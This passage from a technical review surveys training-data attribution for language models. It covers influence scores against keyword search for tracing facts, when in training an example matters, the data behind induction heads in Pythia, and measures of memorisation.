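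As with the planted facts above, BM25 benefits here from names that the question and its source share. Akyürek and colleagues also invented facts about numbered entities and wrote each entity in several ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". Of the ten texts TracIn ranked highest, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% for BM25. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25 did much worse on the Wikipedia facts when the questions were paraphrased. In one of its examples, BM25's second-highest text contradicted the query.

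### TrackStar and BM25 on 5,415 facts

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately for the facts they traced with TrackStar. They first searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia introductions, of which an average of 2.5 state a given fact. They then searched C4, the collection of web text that made up the model's whole training corpus. For C4, another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact, with error rates of 11% to 13% in a manual check.

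| Texts searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.37 | 50% | 0.90% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.83% |
| C4 | Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 2% | 0.04% |
| C4 | Gradient cosine similarity | 0.25 | 39% | 1.95% |
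| C4 | TrackStar | 0.34 | 52% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found did better in the tail-patch test. In that test, they even had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact.

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, because they estimate the effect of one extra training step by comparing gradients. Even so, the plain dot product scored almost zero on C4, where it often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

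The test also adds a text after training has finished, whereas attribution is about how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without that text. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may score low because the model has little left to learn from it. The low score of the Wikipedia sentences that state the fact is therefore only weak evidence that they were unimportant during training.

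As models get larger and train for longer, the texts that TrackStar ranks highest state the fact more often. This suggests that better models learn facts more from texts that state them. Even the largest model that Chang and colleagues tested answered only 32% of the full set of factual questions correctly, so the most influential texts may state the answer more often for a model as capable as Olmo 3 32B.

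### Influential texts that do not state the fact

For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. The share that stated the fact was lower when the names appeared together in more than 10,000 passages, perhaps because the model had learned those facts so early that their gradients had become small.

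Some passages seem to make an answer more likely in general. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages repeated many times that an entry was available only in English. Other passages link a name to a place. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage for that question was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name.

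In other cases, the passage supplies one step of an inference. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. A few results look like noise. For the question of where Cadillac was founded, one result was a description of a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7% of the top passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were defensible. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have one. Most of the other errors look more like guesses from partial information than mistakes copied from a text.

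### Training with and without a fact

To keep retraining feasible, Sindlinger and colleagues used GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters. They trained each model once on all the data and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or set of facts. They then computed influence scores for test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences were probably the reason the two models differed on these items.

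The grammar tests measured whether a model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" to "There are all cars". The models for these tests were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus. The factual questions were multiple-choice, with 32 options on average, and a model had to answer three versions of each correctly. For facts, the team also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They included only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten sentences.

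To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both entities, counting other names and adjectives such as "French" as mentions. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. The table gives results for the largest models. The last column uses the best of three influence methods (plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) and ranks sentences by how much more they favour the right answer than the wrong one.

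| Property removed | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Share of top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or question | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
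| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | at most 26% |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four constructions and TrackStar was best on facts. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since it only had to match the word, and equalled the best influence method on questions. It did worse than the influence methods on facts, largely because sentences were ranked by the difference between their scores for a correct and an incorrect answer. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves BM25 with little more than the word "France". BM25 did much better when sentences were ranked by the correct answer alone.

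Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model even though it contains no reflexive. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 66% of sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

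Some of the single-name sentences are probably a side effect of the method. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. But some of the misses may have helped the model learn the fact. They counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both entities, although they had removed many sentences that named just one.

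The small fall in factual accuracy is the net result of larger changes in which facts the model got right. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. After filtering removed the supporting sentences, the model still got 398 of these right and got 261 (40%) wrong, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. On Common Corpus, the filtered model still got 61 of the 113 facts that the full model had got right.

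The gains may come from reduced competition between answers. With fewer training sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model can give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders, and the team used only one seed, so some answers would have changed even without filtering.

### Faulty scores or indirect evidence

If the top-ranked texts do not state a fact, the influence scores may be wrong, or the model may have learned the fact partly from indirect evidence.

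The facts that Yu and colleagues planted show that scores can be faulty. Even when each made-up function had only one source document, EK-FAC ranked another document first about 30% of the time. In another case, the right document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the usual loss and first with the negative log-odds. The model was the same both times, so the low rank came from the scoring method, not from how the model had learned the fact.

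To find out whether models use indirect evidence, researchers have to remove the direct evidence and retrain. *TRAK* did this with a small mT5 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia introductions. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the chosen facts by 34%. Removing the texts labelled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%, and removing BM25's top texts lowered it by 10%. The paper suggests that the model may combine facts. For example, it could work out which country has the largest pyramid from "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt".

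But mT5 was pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so the facts may have come from there. The texts that TRAK found might then have taught the model how to answer such questions, or brought out facts it had partly learned. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their model from scratch, which rules out this possibility and makes their result stronger evidence. Their model kept 60% of its facts although it was never trained on the deleted sentences. However, their filter may have missed some statements of the facts, and a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list using loose associations that would be too weak to produce the answer without the list.

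In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) examined the same question using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model first got right at a certain checkpoint, went back 150 or 500 steps, and repeated that stretch of training with altered data. When they replaced every document that named both the subject and the answer (0.5% to 4.7% of documents), accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer (17% to 44% of documents), accuracy fell to that baseline, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

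The documents that named only one of the two must therefore have mattered, but not all of them were indirect evidence. The search required exact names, so a page about "the French capital, Paris" that never used the word "France" counted as naming only one. The models had also trained for at least 1,500 steps before the altered stretch and could have learned part of a fact from direct statements in that earlier data.

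The same study shows that texts found by keyword search can strongly affect a model's accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that BM25, a keyword search method, ranked highest for three sets of exam-style questions. Accuracy on questions the models had just learned fell by 13 to 42 points, though it stayed well above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer.

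Both explanations are therefore partly right. Influence scores miss sources that must have mattered, and models can keep a fact after most of the sentences that state it are removed from the training data. It is still unclear how much each explanation contributes to a typical list of top-ranked texts, because none of these experiments removed only the influential texts that do not state the fact. If removing those texts lowered accuracy more than removing similar texts with low scores, this would show that they provide indirect evidence for the fact. Small models would be enough for this test, since repeating all the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues would take only about 730 processor-hours.

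## When in training an example matters

The influence formula gives two copies of a text the same score, even if the model trained on one copy in its first hundred steps and on the other in its last hundred. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is correct if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, because then the order of the data can't change the result. Language model training meets neither condition, so the order may matter.

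Wang and colleagues therefore study a single use of a text $x$, at training step $t$. They ask how the query's loss would change if a second run left $x$ out of that step and repeated everything else. Unrolling estimates this effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Hara and colleagues. A Wikipedia article that occurs three times in the Pile has three such effects, which can all differ.

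Researchers can use Pythia to test whether timing matters, because its checkpoints are public and the order of its training data is known. They can compute a text's influence before and after the step at which a model trained on it, or repeat part of the run without that text.

### Early, middle and late texts

Wang and colleagues estimated this effect while training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of the Pile. They looked at each example's influence on the final model's loss on held-out text, adjusting for the changing learning rate. Average influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

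The first texts have large gradients and make large changes, much of which survives. Later training wears down the effect of the texts that follow, so those near the end have an advantage. For plain gradient descent, the lasting change that $x$ makes to the parameters is approximately $-v_t(x)$, where

$$v_t(x)=\eta_t\Big[\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)-\sum_{s>t}\sum_{z\in B_s}\big(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)\cdot\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)\big)\,v_s(z)\Big]$$

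and $B_s$ is the batch at step $s$. The subtracted part is large if later texts have gradients similar to that of $x$. An early article about Ouagadougou therefore loses influence if the model later trains on many others like it, and keeps more if it remains one of the few.

A training experiment supports the importance of the early and late periods. Selecting texts that matched a validation set worked almost as well when done only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 as when done throughout training. But a small digit classifier is the only model on which Wang and colleagues compared their scores with the effects of actually removing examples. Their formula also treats Adam as plain gradient descent, which Deng and colleagues found to be a major source of error.

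### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues asked which kinds of text matter at each stage, without choosing a query. They define the influence of a batch as the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters, $\theta_T$:

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

If $\Delta$ is the whole update and $\Delta_k$ the part that comes from example $k$, that example's share is

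$$2\,\Delta_k\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\Delta_k\cdot\Delta$$

They estimated these shares from public checkpoints for 18 configurations. Six were deduplicated Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and twelve were PolyPythia runs with 160 or 410 million parameters. To check the estimates, they reran three stretches of the 70-million-parameter model's training and saved every step. The rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 0.59 from step 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 from step 10,000 to 11,000, and 0.95 from step 100,000 to 101,000.

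In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average influence peaked around step 40,000. Before step 70,000, at most about 1% of sequences pushed the model away from its final parameters, but near the end of training 8 to 10% did. Texts that are hard to predict contributed most in the middle of training.

Scores also varied with the subject of the text. During the first half of training, many of the lowest-scoring 5% of sequences were about science or computing. Later, literature became more common among the lowest-scoring sequences, and science and computing among the highest-scoring.

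This shift was only partly consistent across model sizes. Models with at least 410 million parameters had similar patterns among their lowest-scoring texts. In the two smallest models, the share of science and computing texts among the lowest scores instead rose towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. The highest-scoring texts followed no single pattern across all six sizes. The changes were similar across seeds, except in one 410-million-parameter run whose training had failed. Changing the data order made slightly more difference than changing the initial parameters.

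How far training on an example moves a model towards its final parameters is different from the effect of removing that example. In the earlier illustration, a model trains once each on 1, 2 and 6, and its estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.25, then to 3.625.

| Example | Progress towards 3.625 | Change in the final estimate if its step is skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 4.125 | −0.375 |
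| 6 | 5.641 | −2.375 |

The first number accounts for 26% of the progress but only 4% of the summed removal effects, because later training steps overwrite most of its effect.

The measure also can't be used to identify which texts gave the model a particular ability, because it is based on distance between parameters rather than differences in behaviour. A text may improve one ability while moving the parameters away from their final values. When Nishida and colleagues instead used the loss on held-out science texts as the query, science texts were strongly over-represented among the most helpful examples early in training, when many of them did little to move the parameters towards their final values. They did not train a model with science texts saved for later, so their results don't show that doing so would produce a better model.

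### When a helpful example becomes harmful

An example's influence on a query can change sign during training. Lee and colleagues predicted this from singular learning theory, which covers models whose Hessian has no inverse. According to the theory, such a model can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another.

They measured influence with the Bayesian influence function, the covariance between two losses as the parameters move at random. If a share $\pi$ of the sampled parameters belongs to $U$ and the rest to $V$, the covariance is

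$$\pi\,\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_x,q)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_x,q)+\pi(1-\pi)(\bar\ell_U-\bar\ell_V)(\bar q_U-\bar q_V)$$

where the bars stand for average losses within each kind of solution. The last term is zero before and after the switch and largest halfway through. Suppose the switch lowers the loss on $x$ by 2 and the query's loss by 1. The term is then 0.18 when a tenth of the samples have switched and 0.5 when half have. If the switch instead raises the query's loss by 1, the term reaches −0.5, which could make a helpful example temporarily harmful. The sign can also change for good if the covariance within $V$ differs from that within $U$.

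Lee and colleagues tested how an example's influence changes during training, using a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. While it was learning what animals have in common, training on the dog helped it predict the sparrow's features. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse.

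They then retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. The differences in loss followed much the same course as the influence scores. This agreement is less impressive because they had chosen the sampler's settings to match those differences, but a mathematical derivation for this network gave the same pattern.

In another check, they removed the dog for only 100 passes over the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 most harmed learning about the cat, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The critical period came earlier for the sparrow. They measured the losses during the 100 passes, so this test shows when the dog affected learning, but not how a brief removal would change the finished network.

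### Brackets and repeated phrases in Pythia

Lee and colleagues also tracked how types of token influenced each other during the training of Pythia-14M. Very early on, training on opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. Soon, as the model learned to tell the two apart, training on one made it worse at predicting the other.

Another type consisted of tokens that complete a repeat of an earlier pair, such as "Faso" after a second "Burkina". Influence among these tokens began to grow around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Models predict these tokens with induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token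 that followed it.

Induction heads form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models studied by Olsson and colleagues. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that they emerge in Pythia models around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Disabling a head in a finished model can show that the model depends on it, but not what caused it to form. To find the cause, researchers have to change training while the head is forming.

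Lee and colleagues did this with a 3-million-parameter model. For 500 steps at a time, they multiplied the loss on repeated pairs by four. All runs started from the same parameters and used the same data order.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
| 2,000–2,500 | Little change in timing |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Faster formation |

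The heads formed around step 7,000 without extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. The same kind of text could therefore speed up or delay the same ability, depending on when it received more weight.

The kinds of text that help most can also change during training. *MathaMAGICal* found that worked examples were most over-represented among helpful blocks before the model could solve any test problems, while single facts were most over-represented as the skill was appearing. The paper's scores passed retraining tests over short windows.

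### Tracing an induction head to its training texts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, computed which training texts strengthen a particular head. They changed the influence formula in two ways. The query is a measure of how well the head does its job, and the calculation includes only that head's parameters, $\theta_h$:

$$\mathcal I_h(x)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f(\theta)^{\top}\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(x;\theta)$$

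Here $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian for those parameters. For an induction head, $f$ measures how much the head directly favours the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. A higher $f$ means a stronger head, so the minus sign makes scores positive for texts that strengthen it. The formula leaves out indirect effects, such as when a text strengthens another head that the induction head depends on.

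Chen and colleagues retrained four small Pythia models with the original settings and data order, and saved extra checkpoints while the heads were forming. They scored every sequence in that period and selected roughly the top tenth. They removed these sequences in one set of runs by blocking their gradients, and inserted extra copies in another.

| Model | Steps searched | Sequences scored | Sequences selected | Copies inserted at step |
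|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 800 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 removed, 100,000 copied | 600 |

Removing the selected sequences delayed or weakened the induction heads, while removing the same number of random sequences had little effect. Inserting extra copies of the selected sequences made the heads form sooner than random insertions did. Experiments on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, gave similar results.

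Many of the top-ranked texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings of characters. This fits the finding in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) that the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs strongly affect whether induction heads form. But repeated pairs do not fully explain the selected texts' effect, because Chen and colleagues found a weaker effect when they inserted other texts with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences.

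To test the patterns directly, the researchers had a language model describe the structure of the top 2,000 texts for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate new texts with the same structure. Adding these texts to training raised the induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the right earlier token, by 10 to 16% in all four models by the end of the period. The generated texts had new content, so their structure must have caused at least part of the improvement.

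The models with removed or repeated sequences eventually reached similar induction scores, so the selected texts changed how soon the heads formed but not whether they formed. Two other results fit this explanation. Influential texts were spread evenly over the period rather than concentrated just before the heads appeared. When Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients of a random 95% of sequences during the period, the induction score still rose. Almost any text repeats some words, so the remaining sequences could teach the same skill.

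The success of Chen and colleagues' early insertions does not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that early extra weight can do harm. Chen and colleagues inserted their copies shortly before or while the heads were forming, so they did not test the much earlier period in which Lee and colleagues saw delays.

Chen and colleagues also scored texts for induction heads in two OLMo 2 models, which took 80 processor-hours for the 1-billion-parameter model and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring texts again contained repetition, but it was often looser, as in lists, tables and phrases built on the same template. Retraining would have taken too much computation, so it is unknown whether these texts affected how quickly the heads formed.

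### Attribution from a finished model

A score computed only at the final checkpoint can easily miss the texts that helped build an induction head. By then the model has had the head for almost the whole run and already predicts many repetitions well, so the repeated parts of a LaTeX document may have gradients close to zero.

A low score can still correctly predict how removing a text would affect the finished model. If Chen and colleagues' results hold for the full run, leaving out the influential texts would change the finished model's induction heads very little, so the score would be misleading only as an explanation of how the heads arose. The distinction between the outcome and how it arose matters less for a fact with few sources, because other texts may not be able to replace the missing ones. Removing an article about Ouagadougou could then change which facts the finished model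 can reproduce, as well as when it learns them.

A text that helped early in training can have a negative score at the end, as the dog did for the sparrow. Combining scores from several checkpoints may not solve this, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, positive and negative influence can cancel. A text with scores of +3 and −3 would look as irrelevant as one that never mattered. For a text used only once in training, this cancellation affects TracIn's checkpoint version but not exact unrolling, which has only that one use to account for.

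On Pythia, a researcher can avoid some of these problems by starting from the checkpoint just before the model used a text and following the query through later checkpoints. With Pythia-70M, repeating the rest of the run without the text is practical even for early texts, taking about two processor-hours for a text used at step 140,000 and four processor-days for one used at step 3,000. In the longer rerun, even a small change could have a visible effect, so the researcher should also try leaving out a few random sequences at the same step and check that the text's effect is larger than theirs.

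## What attribution shows about memorisation

A language model that repeats a training passage word for word might have produced the same words without training on that passage, because the data held other copies or the words were easy to predict. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and a text can count as memorised under one definition but not another.

### Reproducing a text and depending on it

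Extractable memorisation concerns what training text a model can reproduce. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) call a training text $k$-extractable if the model continues it word for word when prompted with $k$ tokens of it. They set $k$ to 32, checked the next 32 tokens, and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

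Counterfactual memorisation concerns how much a model's performance on a text depends on having trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb E_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb E_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the data, $A(S)$ is a model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The first average covers subsets that contain $x$, and the second covers subsets that do not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

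Self-influence is the influence of a text on its own loss. In the influence formula, the query is then $x$ itself:

$$\mathcal I(x,x)=\nabla\ell(x;\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$$

The self-influence of a training example $x$ is never negative, and it estimates how much worse the model would predict $x$ if it had been trained without it. Self-influence is therefore an estimate of counterfactual memorisation that uses loss instead of accuracy.

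Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with 112 million parameters on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Models trained on a news report in capital letters predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't, giving it a memorisation score of 0.65. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the data contained many similar notices that differed mainly in the company's name and the prices.

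A text can have a high counterfactual score without being extractable. Suppose that training on a text raises a model's accuracy on it from 20% to 85%. If the model's errors were independent, it would get 32 tokens in a row right about 0.6% of the time. A text can also be extractable with a counterfactual score near zero. For example, a model can continue a list of consecutive numbers perfectly without having trained on that list.

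The influence formula can also underestimate how much the model depends on well-predicted text, because such text has small gradients. For example, if the model predicts a one-token text with probability $p$, and no other text affects the parameters involved, the undamped formula predicts that removing the text would raise its loss by $(1-p)/p$, or 0.01 if $p$ is 0.99. If removing it actually lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the loss would rise by 0.68.

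### One copy and a thousand copies

The definitions can diverge widely. Suppose, for example, that a model reproduces a text with probability $k/(k+10)$ after training on $k$ copies of it.

| Copies | Probability of reproduction | Fall after removing one copy | Fall after removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.0008 | 0.91 |
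| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |

The model is eleven times as likely to reproduce the text that has 1,000 copies in the training data as the text that has one. Yet each of the 1,000 copies appears about 9,000 times less influential than the single copy. The effects of removing each copy separately add up to only 0.01, while removing all 1,000 together would lower the probability of reproducing the text by 0.99.

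Real curves have a somewhat different shape from the invented one. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. The model could reproduce very little after a few repetitions. The share it could reproduce then rose, but each added repetition had less effect at high counts. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites earlier work in which reproduction rose more than proportionally with the number of copies. The invented curve probably rises too quickly at the start, so removing a text's only copy may often make no difference to whether the model can reproduce it.

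Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates by retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 appeared once and another 100 appeared in five versions, the original and four that each differed from it by one random token in the answer. They trained 1,000 models this way, each on a random half of the data, and computed the influence of every record on every other. They measured reproduction with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording.

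| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (change in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the true one | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, but the models' answers matched them five times as well. Anyone who used self-influence to find text at risk of leaking would therefore pick the wrong records. The last row suggests that looking at the whole list of influential texts would work better. For one record with near-duplicates, the five largest influences came from its five versions. The same ratio also revealed near-duplicates that already existed in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One photograph influenced the prediction for its near-duplicate as much as the near-duplicate itself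 did.

These were exact comparisons from a thousand retrained models. Influence scores for a pretraining corpus contain far more error, so a gap between their two highest-ranked texts is weaker evidence.

### The sequences that Pythia can reproduce

Biderman and colleagues tested the first 64 tokens of every Pythia training sequence and published lists of those the models had memorised. Each sequence has 2,048 tokens, so the test covered about 3% of the training text.

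A small model's list of memorised sequences misses most of what a large model memorises. The 12-billion-parameter model could reproduce 96% of the sequences on the 70-million-parameter model's list, but these made up only 20% of the larger model's list. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's list included 80% of the sequences on the 12-billion-parameter model's list. The list for an early checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model, after about a sixth of its training, included only half.

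Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used the lists in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, where they switched off 396 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B. The model then reproduced only 2,875 of 20,000 listed sequences, although it predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than before. Its training had not changed, so a model can have learned from a text that it fails to reproduce.

Exact reproduction is also a fragile test of memorisation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the listed sequences they sampled. They suspect small numerical differences between computers, since a single changed token is enough to fail the test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead measures the probability that a text appears at least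 once in $n$ random continuations. A text with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each continuation has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000, even if greedy decoding never produces it. By this measure, larger Pythia models mostly had higher extraction rates, and code was easier to extract than Wikipedia articles.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the listed sequences by the likely reason models reproduced them. A sequence counts as recitation if the training data contained at least six copies of it, as reconstruction if it follows a simple pattern, such as repeating a phrase or counting, and as recollection otherwise. Recitation accounted for most of the memorised text at every model size, but the share of recollection rose from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest.

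Influence scores should be most informative about recollected text, because its influence is divided among few exact copies. Each copy of a recited text may get a low score, and reconstructed text may have no particular source. Recollected text can still have many sources, however, since many of the recollected texts were legal or religious passages, which often exist in slightly different versions.

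### Memorisation estimated from the order of the data

Pythia's fixed data order allows an estimate of counterfactual memorisation without any retraining. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the model improved on a group of texts from just before it trained on them to some later checkpoint. From this they subtracted its improvement over the same period on texts it never trained on:

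$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

$\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability, at checkpoint $c$, of the texts used at step $g$, and $g=\infty$ marks the unused texts. If the log-probability of the trained texts rises by 12 and that of the unused texts by 9, the estimated memorisation is the difference, 3. The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both groups if it had trained on neither.

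Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, Lesci and colleagues treated all batches between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each group. They used the deduplicated models and looked mainly at the first pass through the data. Memorisation just after training on a group was strongest while the learning rate was high. Memorisation of each group then faded for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. It disappeared in the 70-million-parameter model, while larger models retained more. By the end of the first pass, many groups no longer had detectable memorisation, and the groups trained on most recently had the most.

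The original Pythia study found that a sequence's position in training did not affect whether the model memorised it. Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with that study to different measures and statistics. Both findings could be right, because a text's log-probability can fall well before or after the model stops reproducing the text exactly.

The pattern over training was also similar in the 12-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter models. Group averages apparently carry over between model sizes, although lists of individual sequences differ greatly. The method cannot identify a source, because a group's average might come from slight memorisation of every sequence or strong memorisation of a few.

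### Why rare texts persist

Eichin and colleagues examined single sequences in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with equally frequent sequences that the finished model could not reproduce. At each checkpoint, they inserted the sequences into a batch, simulated a training step, and split the resulting change in a sequence's loss into parts. With the sign reversed from theirs, each part is

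$$\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos\big(\Phi(x),u\big)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the average gradient of the sequence's loss along the step, and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from one text or from weight decay. The cosine is positive if the update makes $x$ more likely and negative if it makes $x$ less likely.

In Pythia-1B, the alignment between the update from a sequence and that sequence's own gradient was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for those the model did not memorise. Updates from the rest of the training data had negative alignment with recited sequences from step 256 onwards, but almost none with recollected ones. Other texts therefore keep undoing what the model has learned about a recited passage, which would explain why the model needs many copies to memorise it. A recollected text can stay memorised after the model has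 trained on it a few times, because later updates barely affect what the model learned from it.

The explanation is based on small samples and simulated steps that left out Adam's running average of past gradients. Eichin and colleagues also found that the losses of recollected texts had separated from those of comparable texts by step 1,000, and concluded that much memorisation happens very early. But a text that occurs five times in 143,000 steps has only about a 3% chance of appearing in the first 1,000, so the model cannot have memorised most of these texts by then. The texts it later reproduced must have been easier to predict from the start, or the model had already trained on similar ones.

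### Completing a text that was never in the data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models completed exactly. To test the effect of removing the source, they deleted these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

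When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of the passages from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. They searched for the origins of some of the passages that the models could still complete, and found a near-duplicate in the data for each one. Many of the passages that the models completed even after the strictest filter were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

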